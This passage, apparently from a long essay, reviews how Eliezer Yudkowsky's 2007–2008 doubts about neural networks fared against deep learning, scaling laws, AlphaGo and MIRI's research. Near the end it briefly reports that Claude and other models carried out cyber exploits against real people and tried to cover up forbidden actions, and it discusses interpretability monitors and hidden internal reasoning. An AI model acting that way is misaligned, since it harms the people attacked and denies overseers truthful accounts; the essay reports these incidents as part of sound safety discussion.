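where S is the wing's area, V is its speed through the air, C depends on its shape and angle, and k is a constant. The usual value of k was 0.005. The gliders that the Wrights built in 1900 and 1901 produced much less lift than they had calculated, so in late 1901 they built a small wind tunnel and measured the lift of about 200 model wings. From their own measurements they put k at about 0.0033. The old value overstated lift by half, and a designer who relied on it would have set the minimum flying speed about 19% too low. The brothers then made hundreds of flights in a new glider before they added an engine.

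The Wrights did this without a theory of why a wing's shape gives it the lift it has. Mathematicians were working out the first good one in the same years, but the Wrights did not use it. They predicted how a machine would behave using a formula with measured numbers in it. Early on, Wilbur Wright had also got the idea of twisting the wings for balance from watching birds do it.

Yudkowsky was therefore right that resemblance to a bird contributed nothing to the final design. But the example supports only the modest claim that people need a way to predict what a design will do, which experiment can provide. It does not support the stronger claim that they must understand how something works before they can build it.

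A reader made a similar point in 2023 with the Montgolfier brothers, who built the first hot-air balloon to carry people. They saw that fabric could float above a fire and concluded that the smoke was lifting it. Their balloons flew even though the theory was wrong, but they burned damp straw and wool to make more smoke when a clean, hot fire would have worked better. This fits a milder remark in *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, that working without insight makes everything "difficult and tedious and annoying".

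### Building a mind without understanding it

*Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* opens with a conversation Yudkowsky remembered with a man outside the field. The man asked whether Yudkowsky was using neural networks, and Yudkowsky answered "emphatically not". The man protested that networks were wonderful because they solved problems without anyone knowing how. Yudkowsky replied that ignorance is a fact about the ignorant person, so it cannot be what makes a network work better. He added that even if someone could build an AI this way, they would have no grounds to expect a good outcome, and for all they knew it would "go out and slaughter orphans".

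He then listed five plans for building AI without understanding intelligence:

- Buy a supercomputer as fast as the brain and run the best available neural-network algorithms on it.
- Wait for the internet to become so large and complex that intelligence emerges from it.
- Enter a huge number of common-sense facts into a computer and let it reason about them.
- Scan a human brain in enough detail to duplicate its parts.
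- Evolve an AI by simulating natural selection.

Yudkowsky wrote that the belief behind all these plans was "not necessarily false". He said that copying a brain and simulating evolution would both work with enough time and resources, though evolution might need a computer the size of the moon and a quintillion simulated planets. So he did not think understanding was strictly necessary, but he thought that people who try to do without it fall into bad habits of thought and promise more than they can justify. He compared them to alchemists, who lacked chemistry and instead memorised things they could do with acid and complained about how hard it was to make the Philosopher's Stone.

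He gave no such assurance about the supercomputer running neural networks, and this omission is the best evidence in the essay that he doubted them. Readers told that two of five plans will work naturally infer that he had little hope for the other three, but he did not say they would fail. One later reader suggested that he meant a large network running a fixed algorithm, not one that learns new algorithms by gradient descent, but this is hard to believe because he had described the networks in *Failure By Analogy* as trained by backpropagation.

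Hanson replied that some systems are "a mass of details" that people can master only by mastering the details. He also asked how many great insights AI would need and how often such insights come along, and thought the record was not encouraging. Yudkowsky answered that whether compact insights exist is a separate question from whether people will find them in reasonable time. The next day he described wearing himself out on a walk by asking how much of the AI problem reduces to large insights and how much is "unavoidable nitty-gritty". He knew that a lot depended on his answer, since he was trying to make himself doubt it.

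In an exchange the day before this essay, Hanson made the clear negative forecast about learning, although Yudkowsky is usually seen as the sceptic. Hanson wrote that it was "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. He thought AI would need a great deal of accumulated content, as in Cyc, a project to give a computer common-sense knowledge. Yudkowsky asked whether a human baby counted as an architecture that learns from raw data. Hanson said that a baby also inherits a lot of information about which patterns to look for. Yudkowsky said that this was much like his own picture of an AI, except that an AI would start with substantially less built in.

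In the same exchange, Yudkowsky made one of his few specific claims about design, that nobody could leave "Bayes' Rule, or causal graphs, or modus ponens" out of the first system. (Modus ponens is the rule that derives B from A and "if A then B".) Hanson pointed out that babies do without Bayes' rule and modus ponens. Yudkowsky explained that by Bayes' rule he meant updating on evidence, not a written formula, so a network that learned to update would meet the requirement. He did not similarly explain what he meant by causal graphs, so it is unclear whether a network that learned to reason about causes would count, or whether he wanted designers to build the graphs in.

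### Opaque methods and Friendly AI

Yudkowsky (2008) treated neural networks mainly as a safety problem in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He accepted that networks had become more powerful over decades of small adjustments. He objected that users have no idea how a network makes its decisions, and that nobody can easily make it transparent, because its inventors had not been thinking about Friendly AI.

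The chapter illustrates the danger with a story, probably a legend, about a network that the US Army trained to spot camouflaged tanks. The network did well on the researchers' photographs, including ones it had not seen before, but no better than chance in the army's own tests. It had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones, because the pictures with tanks were taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days.

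Yudkowsky objected to evolutionary programming, which breeds programs by random variation and selection, for a related reason. Such a program usually does what its makers ask under the conditions they test, but may also do something else. He thought Friendly AI would have to rewrite itself many times while keeping exactly the same goal, and that neither neural networks nor evolutionary programming could guarantee this. He described a "nightmare scenario" in which the world has mature, powerful, publicly available techniques that can build AI, but researchers would have to redo thirty years of work to build Friendly AI. He compared this to the Y2K problem, in which early programmers failed to foresee what later users would need.

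Yudkowsky was warning that this might happen, not predicting that it would. The warning still matters for how to read the essays, because someone who was sure that opaque methods could never produce advanced AI would have had no reason to fear that they would mature first. The chapter doesn't make clear how likely he thought this was. It also leaves unclear how much he expected neural networks to contribute, because the scenario combines several techniques.

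Bill Hibbard, a researcher who had proposed using supervised learning and reinforcement to give machines good values, objected to a draft. In *Two draft papers*, a mailing-list exchange, Yudkowsky defended his criticism by saying that the problem was general to supervised learning and reinforcement, and that Hibbard could always appeal to a different algorithm without explaining how it would avoid the problem. Hibbard answered that Yudkowsky had relied on examples that "fail trivially", such as primitive neural networks and systems that cannot tell a human from a smiley face, and had not shown a general problem. Hibbard was right that the failure of a weak network does not prove that a strong one will fail in the same way. A stronger network would recognise a human, but that does not by itself show that it has learned the goal its makers intended.

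### How later readers took these passages

By March 2016, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo was beating a champion at the board game Go, at least one LessWrong reader thought Yudkowsky had probably been wrong to bet against neural networks. From 2022, people argued about this in much more detail in comments on the old essays and newer posts. His defenders thought he had criticised a bad inference and the marketing that went with it. His critics, who included the AI safety researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, thought he had misjudged what would work.

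Defenders can point out that, in his conversation with the man who admired neural networks, Yudkowsky said it was bad not to know how they solved problems, but did not deny that they solved them. One defender summed up the position by saying that a person can believe a claim is true and also believe that almost everyone who accepts it does so for poor reasons. Another thought the 2007 essay mocked people with shallow opinions, and that its advice about originality was sound even though the example was "unfortunately timed". This reader also argued that the networks of 2007 were not the ones that later beat Go champions, since most of the difficulty lay in finding the right architecture and buying enough computing power.

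Turner replied that Yudkowsky's example "wasn't just 'unfortunately timed'" and that Yudkowsky was wrong. Turner's best evidence was a comment under *Logical or Connectionist AI?* in which Yudkowsky called himself "no fan of neurons" and added that this might be clearer from his other posts. A defender answered that Yudkowsky was replying to a critic who defended the book *Perceptrons*, and that the same essay enthusiastically described a robot with a twenty-neuron network. Neither answer is very strong. Yudkowsky's reference to his other posts shows that he was describing a general attitude, and he liked the robot because its builders understood how it worked, which was rarely true of trained networks.

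Turner also asked readers to compare how well two hypotheses predict the passages: that Yudkowsky expected neural networks to work, and that he did not. Suppose, for illustration, that the hypotheses start out equally likely and that each of five dismissive passages is twice as probable under the second. If the passages are independent, they favour the second hypothesis by 2⁵, or 32 to 1, which makes it 97% probable. But they are not independent, because irritation with the same enthusiasts could have produced all of them. If they count as only one piece of evidence, the probability is 67%. The true figure is probably between these, so it is reasonable to conclude that he doubted networks.

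The two sides agreed on more than it seemed. The defender who had blamed the timing said he had never claimed that Yudkowsky foresaw the deep-learning revolution, and agreed that the essays were evidence against Yudkowsky's research taste about what would work. Turner edited a comment because he had presented his interpretation of the essays as what Yudkowsky had written. The remaining dispute was mostly about how much a doubt should count against someone who never turned it into a forecast.

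Another critic thought it should count for a good deal, and took the remark about lift as a claim that a missing theory is an obstacle to building AI at all, not just to making it safe. The critic also complained that Yudkowsky often made judgements too vague to score, which let his admirers defend him whatever happened. The complaint is fair, but vagueness limits the credit he can claim as well as the blame. If the essays were not forecasts, they are not evidence that he judged the prospects of neural networks well.

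Yudkowsky was blunt when he meant to rule something out. He said, for example, that logical AI would fail even on a computer the size of the moon. None of these texts contains a comparable statement about neural networks. The closest he came was to say, with hedges, that he expected uniform networks to begin to fail as problems grew.

### The suggestion that he kept quiet

A few defenders suggested that Yudkowsky may have seen the promise of neural networks and said nothing. He thought they were unsafe, so he would not have wanted to encourage more people to work on them. One defender was "pretty sure" he would have kept such an insight out of his public writing. If so, it would be hard to count his silence as a failed prediction.

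Turner answered that Yudkowsky repeatedly brought up neural networks and made fun of them, when he could have avoided the subject if he wanted to draw attention away from it. If Yudkowsky secretly expected networks to succeed, he was misleading his readers. He could also have published a hash of his prediction, which is a short code that a program computes from a text. Nobody can work out the text from the code, but the author can reveal the text later and prove that it existed when the hash was published.

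Turner added that if a hashed prediction would have raised Yudkowsky's reputation, then its absence should lower it a little. Suppose there was a 10% chance that he had foreseen the success of networks, and a 20% chance that he would have left a hash if he had. Without a hash, the probability that he foresaw it is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9) ≈ 0.08.

The fall from 10% to 8% is small because most people who foresee something don't publish a hash of it. The defender thought this rule applied to ideal reasoners, and that for real people it may be fairer to reward correct predictions, penalise wrong ones, and leave alone people who made none. Even so, a scoring rule is not evidence that Yudkowsky made a secret prediction, and his defenders offered no such evidence. He has since said that his intuition about how far such networks would go was wrong.

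### The claims and how firmly he made them

The table includes the claim about logical AI because it is the clearest negative forecast in these essays.

| Claim | Where Yudkowsky made it | How firmly |
|---|---|---|
| Resemblance to a brain is no reason to expect intelligence | *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, *Failure By Analogy* | Stated |
| Computing power alone does not explain intelligence | *Failure By Analogy*, *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* | Stated |
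| A designer must understand intelligence to build it | *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* | Implied as practical advice, but denied as a strict rule |
| Logical AI will fail on any hardware | *Logical or Connectionist AI?* | Stated |
| The first system needs Bayes' rule, causal graphs and modus ponens | A comment to Hanson, December 2008 | Stated, but unclear about what would count |
| Neural networks are opaque and hard to make transparent | The 2008 chapter | Stated |
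| Opaque methods may mature first and be unusable for Friendly AI | The 2008 chapter | Stated as a possibility |
| Thirty years without real AI show that neural networks do not work | *The "Outside the Box" Box* | Tone, and disowned a year later |
| Neural networks will not produce general intelligence | *The "Outside the Box" Box*, the "no fan of neurons" comment, *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* | Mostly tone, with doubt implied in the last |

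## How deep learning won, and how Yudkowsky's statements changed

In 2009 neural networks could read handwritten digits, but other methods were better at recognising objects in ordinary photographs. That year, researchers led by Fei-Fei Li released ImageNet, a large database of labelled photographs. From 2010 they ran an annual contest in which programs sorted such photographs into 1,000 categories. A program got a photograph right if the correct label was among its five best guesses.

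In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a network with eight layers and about 60 million weights in the ImageNet image-recognition contest. They had trained it by gradient descent on 1.2 million photographs, using two graphics cards for five or six days. It got 15.3% of the test pictures wrong, against 26.2% for the runner-up, which used hand-designed image features. Within a few years nearly every serious entrant used a deep network.

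The main ideas, backpropagation and convolution, dated from the 1970s and 1980s. Convolution applies the same small pattern detector to every part of a picture. The team added some useful tricks, but most of the improvement came from more data and faster chips. Yudkowsky was right in 2007 that neural networks were not new, but they had mainly lacked data and computing power rather than a theory of intelligence.

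Convolution fits Yudkowsky's argument in *Selling Nonapples* that a good architecture makes strong assumptions that match the world. A cat looks much the same anywhere in a photograph, and a network with this assumption built in needs fewer examples. But given enough data, a network can learn such regularities without a designer building them in. In 2020 Google researchers trained image networks that mostly lacked the assumption. These networks did worse than convolutional ones when trained on about a million pictures, but slightly better when trained on 300 million.

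### Transformers and scale

Those image networks were transformers, a design that another Google team had introduced in 2017 for translation. In a transformer, each word in a text collects information from the others. The network computes a score s for every word it might draw on, and turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

weight of word j = exp(sⱼ) / Σ exp(sₖ).

If two words score 2 and 0, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. In "the cup fell off the table and it broke", a trained network can give "cup" a large weight when it processes "it". Earlier translation networks read one word at a time, so each step had to wait for the previous one. A transformer can process all the words of a training text at once.

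A language model is a network that learns to predict the next word of a text, or the next fragment of a word. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how the average error L depends on the number of weights N. When data and computing power were plentiful, they found that

L is proportional to N^(−0.076).

Using ten times as many weights therefore cut the error by about 16%, and the pattern held over a very wide range of sizes. The same year, OpenAI released GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights, over a hundred times as many as its predecessor. It could attempt many new tasks after seeing a few examples in its instructions. These results were the clearest evidence against Yudkowsky's expectation that uniform networks would start failing as problems grew.

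By late 2026 such models had proved long-standing mathematical conjectures, and they could do more of their reasoning without writing it out. Anthropic's interpretability team studies what happens inside the company's Claude models. Jack Lindsey, a member of the team, reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way.

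### What happened to the translator and the driverless car

Two of Yudkowsky's own examples of good engineering later turned into neural networks. In 2016 Google began to replace its old translator, which combined two separate estimates by Bayes' rule, with a single network. The network directly estimates the probability of an English sentence e given the foreign sentence a, one word at a time:

P(e | a) = P(e₁ | a) × P(e₂ | e₁, a) × P(e₃ | e₁, e₂, a) × …

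For several pairs of languages, human raters found about 60% fewer errors in the new system's translations than in the old one's, though the test used fairly simple, isolated sentences. The team had given up the division of labour that Bayes' rule suggested, but they still used probability. The network is trained to give a high probability to the words a human translator chose, but nobody designed the steps it takes to get from the original sentence to those probabilities.

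The change in driverless cars was less complete. Stanley's programmers had written separate parts for locating the car, finding obstacles and choosing a path, but the car also learned as it drove. It used lasers to find safe ground nearby and trained its camera to recognise similar ground further ahead. After 2012, developers increasingly used deep networks to recognise objects. In 2024, Tesla released a version of its driving software in which one network, trained on millions of video clips, replaced more than 300,000 lines of code. Waymo, which grew out of a Google project that Thrun had led, also moved towards large learned models, but it combines them with laser and radar sensors and detailed maps. Cars are therefore weaker evidence than translation for learning everything from data.

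Thrun's CES saved work by letting a program fill its gaps from examples. Tesla's engineers took the same idea much further and left little for the programmer to write.

### Why hand-built Bayesian networks lost ground

Exact calculation took a lot of computation even for networks that experts had designed well. QMR-DT, a medical network from around 1990, linked about 600 diseases to about 4,000 symptoms and test results. Its structure was simple, with arrows running only from diseases to findings. But once a doctor observes a symptom, the diseases that could have caused it become relevant to one another, because confirming one explains away the rest. Explaining away made Bayesian networks attractive for the burglar alarm, but it also made them slow. With the best exact method of the time, the work doubled with each additional positive finding, so twenty findings meant about a million terms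 and forty meant about a trillion.

Pictures are harder still for an exact method. Suppose a model has one yes-or-no variable for each point in a picture of 100 by 100 points, and each point depends on its neighbours. An exact method has to merge variables into groups of about 100, and the table for one group has 2¹⁰⁰ entries, or roughly 10³⁰. The network that won the 2012 contest needed about 0.7 billion multiplications to label a picture, however ambiguous the picture was. This comparison slightly favours the neural network, which can be used to answer only the question it was trained on, while a Bayesian network can be used to answer any question about its variables, including which symptoms to expect from a disease.

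A person also has to choose the variables. That is easy for burglaries and alarms, but nobody can list every variable that connects the pixels of a photograph to the word "cat". Researchers did build Bayesian networks with hidden variables and let programs learn what those variables stood for. But to adjust the tables, such a program has to infer the hidden variables for every training example, so every step of learning includes the slow calculation.

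More data may not correct a wrong structure either. Suppose a designer builds a model that treats two pieces of evidence as independent, when one is a copy of the other. Each is nine times as likely if a hypothesis is true as if it is false. Starting from even odds, the model multiplies the two likelihood ratios and gives the hypothesis a probability of 81/82, or 98.8%. The correct probability is 90%. A million more examples would not fix this error, because the model has no arrow connecting the two pieces of evidence. A neural network with enough hidden units can learn that they go together.

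Graphics cards widened the gap because they are fastest when they do thousands of identical multiplications in step, which is most of what a neural network requires. Messages in an irregular Bayesian network often have to wait for other messages. Yudkowsky had praised the method for being parallel and asynchronous, but the hardware that became cheap ran synchronised parallel programs best.

Bayesian networks remained valid, and they were still useful for small problems with little data and good expert knowledge. But in vision and language, large trained networks outperformed models whose variables and probabilities people had written by hand. This is strong evidence against the design reading in those areas, but not against the constraint reading.

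### AlphaGo and the old debate with Hanson

Yudkowsky took the success of deep learning seriously by January 2016, when Google DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had beaten a professional Go player. He wrote that the win was a sign that little time remained before advanced AI, unlike driverless cars or Deep Blue's victory at chess. He was struck that AlphaGo's networks could match strong existing Go programs without looking ahead.

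*AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* records that in March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. After the second game, Yudkowsky (2016) wrote in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* that professionals who thought they saw AlphaGo make mistakes had probably misread the board. AlphaGo was designed to maximise its chance of winning, not its margin, so a position could look even to a human while Lee's chances were shrinking. After Lee won the fourth game, Yudkowsky added a note that this partly invalidated the essay, and that the period in which a machine is superhuman but still has flaws a person can exploit might be longer than he had thought.

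Yudkowsky barely discusses neural networks themselves in the essay. He focuses more on his 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, in which he had argued that one team with an important insight could pull far ahead of everyone else. Hanson's picture of AI development suggested that such a team would buy components from other companies, but Yudkowsky thought DeepMind had just pulled ahead without doing so. Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that a small team can sometimes make a large advance in one product, but that such advances are rare and most progress consists of many small ones.

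AlphaGo had learned partly from records of human games. In October 2017 DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, which had no such records. A single network looks at a position and outputs a probability p for each move and an estimate v of the final result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. A search program uses these to look ahead, which gives a better set of probabilities π. When the game ends with result z, gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce

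(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

plus a small penalty on large weights. The network thus learns to predict who will win and which moves the search will prefer. A better network makes the next search better, and the process repeats over millions of games.

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky pointed out that AlphaGo Zero had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and become superhuman after three days of playing itself. He counted this as evidence for his side, and it does count against Hanson's doubts in 2008 about how much a good architecture could learn from raw data. The evidence is limited because Go has simple rules that a computer can simulate perfectly. Yudkowsky also admitted that he "wouldn't have predicted AlphaGo" and had lost money betting against the speed of its progress. He explained that reality had turned out to be more extreme than his own position.

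AlphaGo Zero supports what Yudkowsky told Hanson about the value of a simple, general architecture, but it also shows that he had underestimated what networks trained by gradient descent could do.

### The discussions with Paul Christiano

In 2021 Yudkowsky debated the pace of AI progress with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expected progress to be fast but fairly smooth. Christiano thought deep learning was turning into an ordinary industry, in which companies spend more and get predictable improvements. Yudkowsky expected more sudden jumps.

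Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether AlphaGo had been one. Christiano estimated that Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength. By DeepMind's figures, the latest version of AlphaGo was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That is 16 years of normal progress in about five years, or 11 years ahead of schedule. Christiano then allowed for better hardware and other distortions, which brought his best guess to about 10 years. He accepted that this was a large jump but attributed it to how little anyone had previously invested in Go. Yudkowsky worried that someone looking back can always find a measure that makes progress look smooth.

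Christiano was also frustrated that Yudkowsky kept treating AlphaGo as a point in his favour without making predictions that could turn out wrong. They eventually found a testable prediction they disagreed on. Christiano gave about an 8% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The result favours Yudkowsky's forecast by a factor of about two, which is some evidence for it, but not decisive evidence.

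In this period Yudkowsky also admitted to the investor Jaan Tallinn that in the 2010s deep learning had "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier" than in the picture he had defended against Hanson. But he told Christiano that GPT-3 had very few applications because it was not quite right and not quite complete, like a car that can handle only 99% of road situations.

### The quarrel over Moravec's forecast

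In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky returned to forecasts based on the brain's computing power. The essay opens with an imaginary Hans Moravec predicting in 1988 that strong AI will arrive "in 2010 or thereabouts" because supercomputers will be as fast as a brain by then.

Readers who checked Moravec's book objected that he had not predicted this. He estimated that a humanlike machine would need 10 trillion operations a second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030, which implies that the price would halve about every 18 months. The heading of that section of the book put human equivalence 40 years away, in 2028. One reader thought he meant a broad range between 2010 and 2030. Yudkowsky seems to have assumed that Moravec expected AI as soon as anyone owned a fast enough machine. An argument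 from computing power could naturally assume this, but the essay presents it as Moravec's forecast.

The hardware arrived early. Virginia Tech built a supercomputer of about this speed in 2003 for roughly $5 million, and by 2020 a $700 gaming graphics card was faster. No human-level AI appeared in 2003, which supports Yudkowsky's point that having enough computing power does not supply the program. But simple learning methods began to work remarkably well once many researchers could afford fast machines, and Moravec's forecast of 2028 looks much better in late 2026 than most forecasts of its time.

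Matching the brain's speed was also not enough. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, which would have taken one of those 2020 graphics cards more than 300 years. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, the essay's main target, accounted for this by estimating how much computing it would take to train a sufficiently capable network and when someone would be able to pay for it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, she gave "transformative AI" a 10% chance by 2031 and 50% by 2052. Yudkowsky rejected the method and expected AI sooner. He gave few numbers, though he had once, not entirely seriously, offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030.

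Astral Codex Ten's later review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, credits Cotra's report with recognizing the importance of scale and predicting the AI boom, but says a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible. Yudkowsky was therefore closer on the date, though Cotra better predicted how the field would get there. His 2008 criticism of calculations like hers became less applicable as researchers found that a general training method improved predictably with more computing power.

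### What he admitted in 2023

Yudkowsky made his plainest admission in a March 2023 podcast interview with Lex Fridman. He recalled saying in the past that "stacking more layers of transformers" would not lead all the way to human-level AI. He said GPT-4 had gone further than he thought this approach would lead, and when Fridman asked whether his intuition had been wrong, he said yes. He also credited the writer Gwern Branwen with having judged the matter better.

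In a TED talk that year, Yudkowsky called modern AI systems "giant, inscrutable matrices" that people nudge towards better performance. He was less definite about the future. His "wild guess" was that AI smarter than humanity would come after zero to two more breakthroughs as big as the transformer.

These admissions are about how fast and how far neural networks would improve. They don't affect his 2008 argument about resemblance to a brain, but they make it harder to argue that he objected only to the marketing.

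It is less clear what he expected to work instead. In 2023 a LessWrong user recalled a Facebook discussion from between 2014 and 2017 in which Yudkowsky said deep learning was not the royal road to human-level AI. The user also recalled, less clearly, that he leaned towards symbolic AI. These memories are unconfirmed, and in January 2026 the same user found some of the old exchanges and warned that they had misremembered important details. A preference for symbolic AI would also be hard to reconcile with the 2008 essays, in which Yudkowsky ruled out traditional logical AI on any hardware. He was plausibly sceptical about deep learning in those years, given what he said to Fridman, but a preference for symbolic AI remains unproven.

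### How the earlier view shaped MIRI's research

Yudkowsky's institute, by then called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), spent most of the 2010s on mathematical theories of ideal agents. Its 2014 explanation of its priorities matched the design reading, but only for safety. MIRI said that models of ideal inference and decision-making were probably not strictly necessary for building general AI, but might well be necessary for making it safe, because engineers could use them as a foundation for components that people can inspect.

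One of the problems came directly from the 2008 idea that Friendly AI must rewrite itself without changing its goal. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove an action is safe, and is deciding whether to build a successor with the same rule and axioms. To approve the successor, it would try to prove, for every action A, "if the successor proves that A is safe, then A is safe". By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if A is provably safe, then A is safe" can already prove that A is safe. An agent that trusted its successor in this way could therefore prove every action safe, including harmful ones.

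This is a real difficulty for agents that act on proofs, but it has little bearing on a trained language model, which has no axioms to pass on to a successor. MIRI did argue that abstract models would apply to many kinds of software, and it listed tools for inspecting AI systems among the useful projects. It also published an agenda on machine learning in 2016, but soon put most of its effort elsewhere. In 2020 it announced that its main research push since 2017 had largely failed, and by 2024 it had made public communication and policy its priority.

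MIRI's bet on a theory of ideal agents was reasonable when nobody knew what kind of AI would come first. It turned out badly because the companies that built advanced AI did not need such a theory, and MIRI had developed few methods that applied to neural networks.

### Whether his conclusions outlived their premises

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that companies grow modern AI instead of crafting it. Engineers understand the training process but not the billions of numbers it produces, so they cannot tell which goals a system will have once it becomes more powerful. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that if anyone builds superhuman AI this way, everyone will die.

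Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that Yudkowsky had once imagined hand-coded systems, and that the story had stayed the same when the technology changed completely. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained more broadly that Yudkowsky and Soares had foreseen neither language models nor how easily developers would get them to behave well, yet said after each surprise that their theory had allowed for it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu have an interest in the dispute because they founded Mechanize, a company whose work critics have called dangerous.

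Duncan Sabien, who works for MIRI but said he could not speak for Yudkowsky with authority, replied that the choice between symbolic AI and deep learning had never been crucial to the argument. He said Yudkowsky had made some guesses about which methods would work, and some were wrong. The central claim, according to Sabien, was that any system capable enough to transform the world would be very hard to make safe, even if its builders understood every part. He said deep learning only makes this worse. His analogy was a game against a strong chess program, where a spectator can predict who will win without being able to predict the moves.

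The 2008 chapter on global risk partly supports Sabien, because Yudkowsky had already warned that opaque methods might mature before anyone could make them safe. His conclusion therefore did not depend entirely on hand-coded AI. But "even worse" follows only if opacity is the main difference between the two kinds of system. Language models also learn from vast amounts of human writing. Barnett and colleagues argue that this matters because gradient descent is more like how a person learns from a culture than like evolution, so training should shape a model's values fairly predictably. Sabien answered that the book's supplementary material covers the role of human text. One critic replied that near-certain extinction is a much stronger claim than "hard to make safe" and needs support from details of how real systems work.

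A theory that covers every kind of AI should also lose some credibility when a rival theory better predicts how existing systems behave. Suppose Yudkowsky's theory implied a 50% chance that models of today's ability would mostly follow instructions, and a more optimistic theory implied 90%. If the two theories were equally likely beforehand, observing that chatbots mostly do follow instructions would lower the probability of his from 50% to 36%. His supporters can reply that the theory is about much stronger systems and implies little about current ones. But then the behaviour of current models, good or bad, cannot strongly support his theory either.

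The more recent evidence is mixed. Barnett and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that repeated testing and correction had made models far more controllable. A year later, Lindsey wrote that Claude and other models had carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and had tried to cover up forbidden actions. These incidents can be explained without assuming that the models had alien goals, but they show that correction still fell short in some cases.

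### Whether people must understand intelligence to build it

Since 2008, companies have built systems that can program, translate and prove theorems, and they did it without understanding intelligence. Such understanding is therefore not strictly necessary for building intelligence, though Yudkowsky did not quite claim in 2008 that it was.

OpenAI did, however, use smaller models to predict GPT-4's final error at guessing the next word, each trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. This is close to the Wright brothers' use of wind-tunnel measurements. OpenAI could use the predicted error to estimate roughly how good the model would be overall, but not which abilities it would have or how it would behave.

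Leading AI companies have since built highly capable models and tried to understand them afterwards. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain fully how a network works, by breaking it into meaningful parts and describing how they interact. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that a complete account had proved difficult, and that the team now prioritized work likely to help with safety within six to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from complete reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

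Anthropic's reasons for the change support the other half of what Yudkowsky said, that people who build a mind without understanding it have little reason to be confident in the result. Developers can often catch problems by reading a model's written reasoning, but Lindsey expects this to get less reliable as models do more of their thinking internally. After an incident, investigators also need to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, and its output may not reveal this. Tools that translate a network's internal activity into text provide a partial understanding that is already useful. They are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on its models, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

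## Whether trained networks contain Bayesian and causal structure

Nobody programs Bayes' rule into a language model, so if gradient descent produces a network that updates on evidence roughly as the rule requires, that supports the constraint reading, on which any accurate mind must approximate probability theory. There is a mathematical reason to expect such updating, and since 2020 researchers have tested for it on problems with known Bayesian answers.

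### Why log loss rewards Bayesian predictions

Networks that predict sequences, including language models, usually learn by minimising log loss. If a network gives probability q to the symbol that comes next, its loss is −log₂ q bits. Suppose that in the training data, symbol y follows context c with frequency p(y | c). The network's average loss in that context is

−Σ p(y | c) × log₂ q(y | c),

which is lowest when q(y | c) equals p(y | c) for every y.

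Now suppose that each training sequence comes from a task with a hidden parameter θ, such as the bias of a coin, and that the next symbol depends on the earlier ones only through θ. Then

p(y | c) = Σ p(y | θ) × p(θ | c),

where the sum runs over the possible values of θ, and Bayes' rule gives p(θ | c). The best prediction is therefore the one a Bayesian would make. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, set out this well-known result as a short theorem. The network never sees θ or a prior. The mix of tasks in its training data does the work of the prior.

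For example, suppose a researcher makes coins whose bias b (the probability of heads) is spread evenly between 0 and 1, flips each one five times, and trains a network to predict every flip. For a coin of bias b, the probability of heads, heads, tails, heads is b³(1 − b), which averages 1/20 over all the coins. The probability of the same four flips followed by another heads is b⁴(1 − b), which averages 1/30. So out of six million training sequences, about 300,000 begin with those four flips, and about 200,000 of these continue with heads. The best prediction for the fifth flip is

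(1/30) / (1/20) = 4/6.

This is what Bayes' rule gives with a uniform prior. After h heads in n flips, the probability that the next flip is heads is (h + 1)/(n + 2). The table compares this prediction with two others.

| Prediction for heads | How a network might arrive at it | Average loss in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Ignoring the flips | 1.000 |
| 4/6 | Bayes' rule | 0.918 |
| 3/4 | Copying the share of heads so far | 0.943 |

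Copying the share of heads gives a loss only 0.025 bits higher than Bayes' rule does, and the difference shrinks as the flips accumulate. After 30 heads in 40 flips, it is about 0.0005 bits. A network that only counts can therefore come very close to the lowest possible loss on long sequences. Short sequences are a better test because, after four heads in four flips, copying the share gives tails a probability of zero, and the loss is infinite if tails comes up next.

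### Where real training can fall short

The theorem describes the best possible predictor. It assumes unlimited data, a network large enough to represent that predictor, and a training process that finds it. The prediction is best only for the mix of tasks in the training data. A network trained only on fair coins should give heads a probability of 1/2 after any number of heads, so its prediction would be wrong for a bent coin.

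Language models are much further from these conditions than the coin example is. Most long passages of text occur only once, so a model has to generalise from similar passages, and the theorem doesn't explain how it will do so. Developers also train chatbots to follow instructions and to give answers that people rate highly, so log loss on ordinary text isn't the only thing that shapes their weights.

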